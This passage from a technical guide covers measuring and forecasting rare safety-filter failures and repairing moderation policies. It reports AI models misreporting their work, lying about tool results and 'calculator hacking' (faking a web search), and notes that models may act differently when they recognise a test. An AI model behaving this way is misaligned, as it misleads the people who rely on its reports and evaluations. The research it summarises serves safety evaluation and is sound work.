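The judge in the example would only reduce the number of expert labels a team needs from 960,000 to about 890,000. The method becomes worthwhile only when wrong flags are no more common than violations.

The method does much better when the outcome is common. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The true rates were close to 50%, and the corrections used human labels for a random tenth of the 400 to 500 comparisons in each set. In some cases, 90% intervals based only on the judge's labels missed the true rate in every random split of the data. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and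 were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about the true rate.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that if a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it is checking, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The example meets that condition, because the filter is wrong on 100 of the million items it passed and the judge is wrong on 1,010. The judge agrees with the experts on 99.9% of items, but the paper also shows that high agreement does not guarantee any saving.

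Their limit applies when experts label items chosen uniformly at random, so a team can avoid it by choosing the items differently. If experts check every flagged item and a random sample of the unflagged ones, the weighted total is still right on average, and far fewer labels go to items that provide almost no information.

### Errors shared by judge and filter

All these calculations use the judge's recall on violations that the filter passed. Its recall on violations in general may be much higher, because the judge may miss the same kinds of violations as the filter. Suppose users send 10,000 violations, the filter misses 1% of them and the judge would miss 10%.

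| | Judge would catch | Judge would miss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter catches | 8,960 | 940 | 9,900 |
| Filter misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The judge's recall is 90% overall but 40% on the violations the filter missed. A team that confirmed the judge's 40 correct flags and divided by 0.9 would estimate that the filter had missed 44 violations, when it had actually missed 100. The correlation between the two models' errors in this table is 0.17, which most people would call weak.

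Measured correlations are often higher. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two answers. Across ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. At that level, the judge in the example would catch only 27 of the filter's 100 misses. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing between answers is a different task from finding rare violations, so these correlations are only a rough guide.

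Shared errors also limit what a team gains by requiring two judges to agree. If two judges each wrongly flag 0.1% of permitted items and their errors are independent, both will flag about one permitted item in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will flag about 560 in a million.

Using the same model family for the judge and the filter is risky and easy to do by accident. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard is based on Llama 3.1, and gpt-oss-safeguard is built on OpenAI's gpt-oss. A Llama judge may therefore share much of its training with either of the first two filters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between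 more accurate models.

But judges from different companies may still make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies, and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. Errors were more alike within model families on one dataset but not on another. The correlation between strong models and small open ones was only 0.07, so adding a weaker model may provide more new information than another strong one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge tended to make mistakes in the same places.

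When the filter checks AI models' replies, the judge may also favour some models over others. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), a GPT-4o judge scored GPT-5's answers 0.85 points higher than people did, its largest overestimate for any model. A Gemini 3 judge scored every model higher than people did, by 0.36 to 1.08 points.

A team can test whether the judge shares the filter's errors by running the judge on filter misses it didn't help find. If the judge catches 90% of violations overall but only 40% of these misses, the team should use 40% in its calculations and look for a different judge. Giving the judge information the filter doesn't have, such as the rest of the conversation, may also help, because some of the filter's mistakes come from missing context.

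### Items that no labeller can settle

Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions of harm. *MUSE* (2026) compared a GPT-5.2 judge with WildGuard, a safety classifier based on a Mistral model. On single exchanges, they agreed 98.3% of the time. On longer conversations, the GPT-5.2 judge counted 35% of replies as harmful under a narrow definition and 69% under a broad one, while WildGuard flagged 59%. Nobody can tell which figure is right without a policy that specifies the definition.

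Experts have the same difficulty. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists rating ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If two experts agreed on 75% of the 1,090 flags in the example, they would disagree on roughly 270, three times the number of real violations. Many wrong flags would probably be easier to judge than those conversations, but even a much lower rate of disagreement would matter.

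When violations are this rare, a few ambiguous items can change the result. If 50 of the million passed items contain half a phone number, and the policy doesn't specify whether that counts as a violation, the residual prevalence is 0.010% under one reading and 0.015% under the other. A judge model might label all 50 the same way because of how its prompt is worded, which would make the estimate look precise even though the policy is still ambiguous.

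## Predicting failures that the test set does not contain

A failure that occurs once in ten million messages will probably not appear in a test of one million, but it will occur about ten times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages daily. Researchers have developed several ways to predict such failures, mostly for language models. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a thousand safe replies and then a harmful one. A safety filter, by contrast, usually gives the same input the same score every time. If it misses a message once, it will miss every exact copy, so its failure rate depends only on what people send.

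This difference affects how much of each method a filter team can use. Replaying recorded traffic needs few changes to work for a filter. Extrapolating from near-failures requires a measure of how close each case came to failing, and a filter's score can serve as one. Methods that sample rare replies are of little use for most filters, but they can show how often the model behind a filter produces something the filter should catch. They also suit a filter that is a language model and writes out reasoning before each decision, because its verdict on the same message can vary.

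### Replaying real conversations

Before OpenAI releases a new model, it can replay conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in July, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. Keep the conversation up to each message, without anything that identifies the user, and drop the rest.
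2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Count the bad replies in each category with a fixed judge model. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The team tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hate, help with violent crime and lying about what a tool had returned. It compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and the other was the assumption that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

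These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

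The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. A category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the adversarially selected prompts. The five changes that only the simulation predicted all concerned extremism or violent wrongdoing. For extremism, the selected prompts had a failure rate of 0.0% with every model, so they could not show a change.

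Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in every release, so even a crude forecast can have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that the rates would not change.

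Overall, the simulation did no better than that assumption (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The category that lowered its overall score most was presenting made-up facts as true. The simulation predicted that this would become about half as common, but it became more common. Its largest relative error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

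Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved their software and registered a second set before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two mistakes. They therefore don't consider it confirmed that the simulation forecast rates better than the selected prompts did (p = 0.047).

### Why the forecasts went wrong

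A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the prompts are the ones its users sent, so any gap between the replayed and observed rates comes from the replay conditions. The difference between the two replays shows the effect of the change in prompts.

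The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect replay conditions, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and has since fixed it.

Tools are a more lasting problem, because the websites and files that a model used during the original conversation may have changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and records of earlier tool results. A judge model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked this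 extra information, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, but they are hard to avoid. Rates often varied more from week to week within a single release than between one model and the next, although changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during each release may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent traffic.

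Each forecast also applies only to the traffic in the sample. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It regenerated only one reply per conversation, so the forecasts don't cover what happens when a user responds to the new model. They also depend on the judge models being right.

Outside researchers can try the same method on public conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic.

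### New kinds of failure in replayed traffic

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated audit of replayed conversations later found it, so the method would have revealed the problem before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations shows how rare a new behaviour can be before the search becomes unreliable. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would always notice a behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour must occur about 20 times on average, a rate of about 0.003%, to have a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times in the sample. The audit found nothing new, but on a service with 100 million replies a day, a behaviour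 just below that limit could still occur almost 3,000 times a day.

Language models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and another advantage of replay is that it is harder for them to recognise. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, a similar share of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the sessions from each kind of traditional test. This matters less for most filters, because they only score text.

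A filter team can replay recorded messages through a new version without generating anything. Most filters don't use tools either, so the replay conditions should be easier to reproduce if the team has stored the context the filter needs. The recording must include messages that the old filter blocked, or the team won't see which violations the new version would start to let through. Replay can't show how people adapt. If the new version blocks a message that the old one passed, the user may reword it until it gets through, but the recorded conversation will continue as before.

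### Extrapolating from near-failures

Replay can count only the failures that occur in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use prompts that almost caused a failure to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. The method, which they developed at Anthropic, has six steps:

1. Draw *m* prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, from the population of interest.
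2. Estimate the probability *p* that each prompt elicits the behaviour, for example by having the model answer it many times.
3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Rank the scores. The highest stands for a prompt that occurs about once in *m* + 1, the second highest for one that occurs about twice in *m* + 1, and so on.
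5. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, where *S* is the share of prompts that score at least *ψ*: log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
6. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back into a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of cases above a given value falls roughly exponentially once the value is high enough, so plotting that share on a logarithmic scale gives a roughly straight line.

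Suppose a team tests 1,000 prompts. The ten highest scores cover the range from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, and the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it elicits the behaviour | |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | From the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | From the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | Forecast |

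With one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts, the team would almost certainly have seen no failures. The worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to elicit the behaviour about one time in six. The same line can also predict the share of prompts that will exceed a given probability, or the chance that at least one of *n* prompts will produce a bad reply. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

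Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make each forecast and 10,000 to 90,000 to check it. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of much larger errors accounts for most of the average. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

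To save computing power, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. A real reply could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues instead generated complete replies and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. If attackers change their methods after release, the line describes only the old prompts. Even without such a change, the ten highest scores may provide little information about a rare kind of prompt that the test missed.

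Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this can matter for real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models they tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example with a small Qwen model, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

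The error in the forecast has several causes. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship is a curve rather than a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test is missing a dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast is too low. Fitting the line better won't fix this when the other prompts contain no information about the missing kind.

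A filter team could apply the same idea to the scores of known violations. Suppose a filter blocks anything above 0.60 and catches all 1,000 violations in a test. Ten of them score below 0.80 and one scores below 0.70. If the share keeps falling tenfold with each 0.10 drop in score, one violation in 10,000 will score below 0.60, for a miss rate of 0.01%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

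The forecast is more precise because it assumes much more. Suppose one real violation in 1,000 uses a new slang word and the filter gives it a score of 0.02. A test of 1,000 violations would have a 37% chance of containing none of these, and the other scores would not reveal them. The true miss rate would be about 0.11%, 11 times the forecast. Near-failures can therefore help predict borderline misses, but not the confident misses that uncertainty sampling also overlooks.

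### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

In the same work, first released in May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group to represent the test and a large group to represent real use. They forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small one, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

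A model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without protection against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses the error to adjust a prompt's score only when the adjustment would lower that prompt's risk.

They tested it with a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Each test had 44 prompts, and each simulated deployment had 891. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so most tests contained none but most deployments contained at least one. On passwords that were not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to reduce the risk lowered the error by a factor of less than 6, and so did correcting the forecast afterwards without changing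 the model. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a navigation game with traps, the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training did. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

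This method needs a large set of scored prompts for training, including some of the dangerous kinds. The experiments tested the trained model only on new prompts of those kinds, so they don't show that forecasts would improve for an attack that nobody had imagined. Training on a score can also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the start of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 full replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained one never did.

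### Estimating the rate of rare replies

Even a prompt that seems safe may have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply to each, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request.

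Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so several methods published in 2026 make failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues make the model more likely to comply by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, then use importance sampling to reweight the altered model's replies. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple counting requires.

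Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model itself to produce the failure and then reweight in the same way. They estimated rates as low as one in a billion, but for events such as the appearance of certain words, whose true probability they could check. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates on the smaller model were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

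A different approach leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many replies partway through and make more copies of those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Each copy gets a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is right on average even if the method chooses the wrong replies to copy. In one story-writing test, the true rate of toxic endings was 1.24 in 100,000. The average estimate from one good setting was 1.25 in 100,000, but individual runs varied by more than the rate itself.

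Because these replies all come from the original model, a team can reuse them after changing its definition of a violation. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the definition of a toxic story. With their better settings, the average estimate from the reused replies was within about 2% of the true rate. Two methods that had aimed their samples at the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

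### A worked example

Safety training makes a failure rare by changing the probabilities of a model's words, and reversing that change makes the failure common again. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare the model before and after training and create a series of altered models:

log *p*(word) = log *p*_before(word) + *α* × [log *p*_before(word) − log *p*_after(word)] + constant.

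Setting *α* = −1 gives the model after training, and *α* = 0 gives the model before training. As *α* rises above zero, failures become more common. ALE measures the failure rate at one high value of *α* and extends a line back to the models of interest.

In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret values. The code fails if its running time could reveal something about the secret. At *α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies failed, or 12.1%. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady slope *s*, then

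rate at *α* = 12.1% × exp[*s* × (*α* − 4.5)].

The slope comes from the same 124 failures, so ALE doesn't need a second measurement. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of those replies' log probabilities, weighted by probability. ALE can calculate each reply's slope from the two models' word probabilities.

If the average slope is 1.7, the model's failure rate is about 0.006% before training and 0.001%, or one in 100,000, after training. A team that sampled 1,024 replies from the trained model would see no failures 99% of the time. With such a long extrapolation, small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot. A slope of 1.5 would triple the estimate for the trained model.

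The line also has to stay straight, but if *α* is too high, almost every reply fails and the rate levels off. ALE looks for the highest suitable value by measuring how much the altered models' output differs from the original's, which requires no labels. ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled replies fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after a case in which the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

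The tests of ALE covered 41 failure rates, down to a few in 100,000, and used 1,024 labelled replies for each measurement. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code.

In one of the misses, the model had to write a function that reads a file safely, and the estimate was about eight times too low. In the direct count, all eight failures came from code that loaded the file safely but didn't handle one type of error. Only one of those eight programs also appeared among the failures of the altered models, which mostly failed in other ways. Reweighting the same replies gave an estimate 24 times too low. When the altered models produced nearly all the real kinds of failure, reweighting was usually more accurate than the straight line.

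| Method | How it finds more failures | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Changes the model's activations | The altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the original |
| Yang and colleagues | Retrains the model to fail | The same, plus a signal that can guide the training |
| Liu and colleagues | Copies promising partial replies | Early signs of failure, without which the results are very noisy |
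| ALE | Reverses the effect of training | A steady slope between the altered model and the original |

These methods all need access to the model's internal workings or its full word probabilities, and they depend on correct labels. They also estimate the failure rate only for particular prompts, and rewording a prompt can change that rate greatly. Angell and colleagues reworded each harmful request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

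They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. The test was fairly easy because nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. A team would still need a representative sample of prompts to estimate a rate for real use.

An operator can multiply these estimates by a filter's miss rate. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the filter misses 1% of those replies, one attempt in a million will get a harmful reply past the filter. The 1% must apply to the harmful replies that this model gives to this prompt. An altered model can supply hundreds of harmful replies for checking that rate, but the operator has to reweight them to match what the original model would write.

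### Rare inputs to a system that always gives the same answer

The setting closest to an ordinary filter is a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next word, for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

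Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A filter team might start with 1,000 typical violations and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. It would make small changes to those to produce 1,000 new messages, then again keep the lowest 100. If the scores of the kept messages fell below the blocking threshold after five rounds, the estimated miss rate would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The changed messages would have to remain violations and be as likely as real messages with similar scores, which is hard to ensure for text.

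Parulekar and Liu vary the model's activations instead of changing text directly, so their estimate depends on a statistical description of normal activations. Earlier methods that searched through text often found no input that triggered the rare output, and so gave an estimate of zero. Such a failed search could easily be mistaken for evidence that a filter is safe.

The best method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Parulekar and Liu found that their method usually did best when the two mattered about equally. When underestimates mattered much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An operator deciding whether to release a filter may prefer the older method, while a team deciding which of ten weaknesses to repair first may prefer the less biased one.

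## Turning a confirmed failure into a changed policy, filter and test suite

A filter may handle a message wrongly because it lacked suitable training examples, or because of a wrong label, an unclear policy, missing context or a badly set threshold. Each cause needs a different repair, and retraining the filter on the message helps only when suitable examples were missing.

### Finding the cause

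| Cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | An expert decides the case again without seeing the earlier label | Correct the label and recheck similar ones |
| Unclear policy | Several experts apply the rule separately and disagree | Rewrite the rule, then relabel |
| Missing context | Experts can decide from the full conversation but not from what the filter received | Give the filter more context |
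| Badly set threshold | Many misses, and few permitted items, score just below the threshold | Move the threshold |
| Too few examples | The other checks find nothing, and the filter fails on many variants | Add examples and retrain |

It makes sense to check the label and the policy first, because if either is wrong, the filter may have been right. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image filters under changing policies, describes a useful form for this. Auditors who find a test case unreasonable record whether it is mislabeled, matches the policy poorly, is ambiguous, or has a faulty image or format. In a separate task, people judge images without seeing the recorded answer, so it can't influence them.

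To check for missing context, the team can run the filter again with more of the conversation. Suppose two players share a phone number by taking turns to type misspelt digits, and the filter scores one message at a time. Training it to block "fore" and "ate" would mostly stop harmless messages. If the score rises from 0.31 to 0.90 when the filter is given the whole exchange, the team should change the filter's input rather than its training data.

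Before changing a threshold, a team needs to count the errors the change would add. On the service with 100 million messages a day, suppose lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 would catch 15 of the 100 daily misses and block 30,000 more permitted messages. That is 2,000 false alarms for each extra violation caught, which may be acceptable for threats to a child but not for mild insults.

The filter's score is a poor indicator of whether the policy is clear. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident on posts that people disagree about, such as satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. Annotators also tend to disagree mostly about likely violations. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two annotators disagreed on 163 of the moderated posts and none of the safe ones.

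### A case where retraining would be wrong

Suppose a player types the first five digits of a phone number and promises to send the rest tomorrow. The filter passes the message, and a reviewer records a miss. The team generates 400 variants of the message and gives 200 to each of two experts. One expert thinks the rule covers only complete numbers and marks 10% of their variants as violations, while the other thinks it covers any attempt to share a number and marks 90%.

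Half of the 400 labels are now "violation", although the two halves contain the same kinds of message. A filter trained on them would learn to score all such messages at about 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.60 it would pass them. This result depends on how many variants each expert labelled. If the strict expert had labelled 300 instead of 200, 70% of the labels would be "violation", and the filter would learn to block the same messages.

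The policy's owners need to choose a rule, such as counting a partial number as a violation only if the players arrange to complete it. The experts can then each label a new sample independently to check that they agree, and relabel the variants. If the owners decide to permit partial numbers, the filter may not need repair.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found similar problems in DICES, a public collection of chatbot conversations with safety labels from many people. They used each person's labels to infer a few rules the person seemed to follow, then compared these with rules inferred from the expert labels. Some people misunderstood the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. These people needed clearer instructions. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject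 or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them and needed clarifying.

Clearer policy wording can't settle every disagreement between annotators. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and the chatbot later changed the subject. Most millennial annotators judged the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about whose values the policy should reflect, and warn that a majority vote hides this question.

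### Using tests to find faults in the policy

A team doesn't have to wait for such disputes to appear in live traffic. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Their method had five steps:

1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
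2. Have a language model write a request that forces a choice between the two values, plus two versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, which the team reduced to 300,000 distinct ones.
3. Collect answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. Score each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favours each value.
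5. Calculate the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, and take the larger of the two as the disagreement.

A disagreement of 1.5 or more counted as high, a level just reached if half the models gave a score of 6 and the other half gave a 3. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The team then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

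| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five answers complied | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that obeys them. All five answers failed together 4.6 times as often in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. In a finer comparison, the share of scenarios where all five failed rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

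Reading the scenarios revealed several kinds of fault in the rules. Some contradicted each other. For a request with both a legitimate and a dangerous use, helping broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. Others were vague, such as the one requiring an objective point of view. The rules also had gaps. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused and only some suggested safer options, but all the replies counted as equally good under the rules.

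The judges' disagreements were also informative. In one scenario, a homeschooling plan left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omission violated factual accuracy. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and kappa across all three was 0.42.

That moderate agreement also limits the findings, because the failure rates depend on which judges the team used. Zhang and colleagues tested only one company's rules and confirmed faults by reading examples, so they don't know how many of the 70,000 scenarios reveal one. The most dangerous subjects are under-represented because the models often refused to write scenarios about them. Searching for disagreement can also miss a conflict that every model resolves the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more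 harm than good, although the rules required them to present any point of view.

A filter team could use the same approach on its own policy by generating cases where two clauses conflict. For example, a player might post a stranger's phone number to warn others that the stranger is dangerous, which breaks a rule on personal information, though a rule on safety warnings may allow it. The team could send the policy's owners the cases on which several judge models disagree.

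### Rewriting a rule without changing its purpose

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five open models judged whether real chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

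A language model then rewrote five of the most disputed rules. A judge model applied each new version in 12 ways, based on methods that courts use to interpret laws, and the program kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. On 5,000 new conversations, disagreement fell sharply for all five rules. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, the average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033, where 0 means complete agreement.

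Such a search can make a rule more consistent by making it weaker. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the new version only forbade promoting or condoning it. A reply that never mentions torture clearly obeys the new rule but may not obey the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its authors intended. The policy's owners should therefore approve any new wording.

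More specific wording also makes it easier to tell whether a model is following the policy. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model that applies whatever policy it is given, notes that a model can often enforce a vague ban on offensive content from general ideas of what is offensive. If the policy lists the forbidden acts and the groups it protects, the model has to rely on the policy's text.

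### Relabelling the golden set

A new rule can change the correct decision on old cases, so the team has to update its reference labels before it tests the filter. At Pinterest, subject-matter experts relabel the existing golden set under the new policy, and the company keeps both sets of labels. Tian and colleagues call the difference between the two sets the policy delta. The policy team can use it to see which decisions will change before anyone alters the filter.

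For example, a golden set of 1,000 items might change like this.

| | Violation under new policy | Permitted under new policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violation under old policy | 400 | 15 |
| Permitted under old policy | 60 | 525 |

The new policy changes 75 decisions and is stricter overall. If the 15 newly permitted items surprise the policy team, the wording probably needs more work.

Pinterest then tests its reviewers and language models against the new labels only. A large improvement on the changed rules could hide a loss of quality on the unchanged ones, although Tian and colleagues argue that the overall result is enough to reveal it. Suppose the old filter gets all 75 changed items wrong under the new policy, along with 30 of the other 925. A retrained filter gets only 10 of the changed items wrong but 60 of the others. Total errors fall from 105 to 70, while errors on the unchanged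 items double. Reporting the two groups separately would show that increase.

Relabelling everything when a policy changes takes a lot of work. *CoPE* used an automated tool to label the same content under different versions of a policy, and people inspected the items whose labels differed. This saves time on clear cases, but it misses any change in the correct label that the tool doesn't detect.

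### Changed content or a changed system

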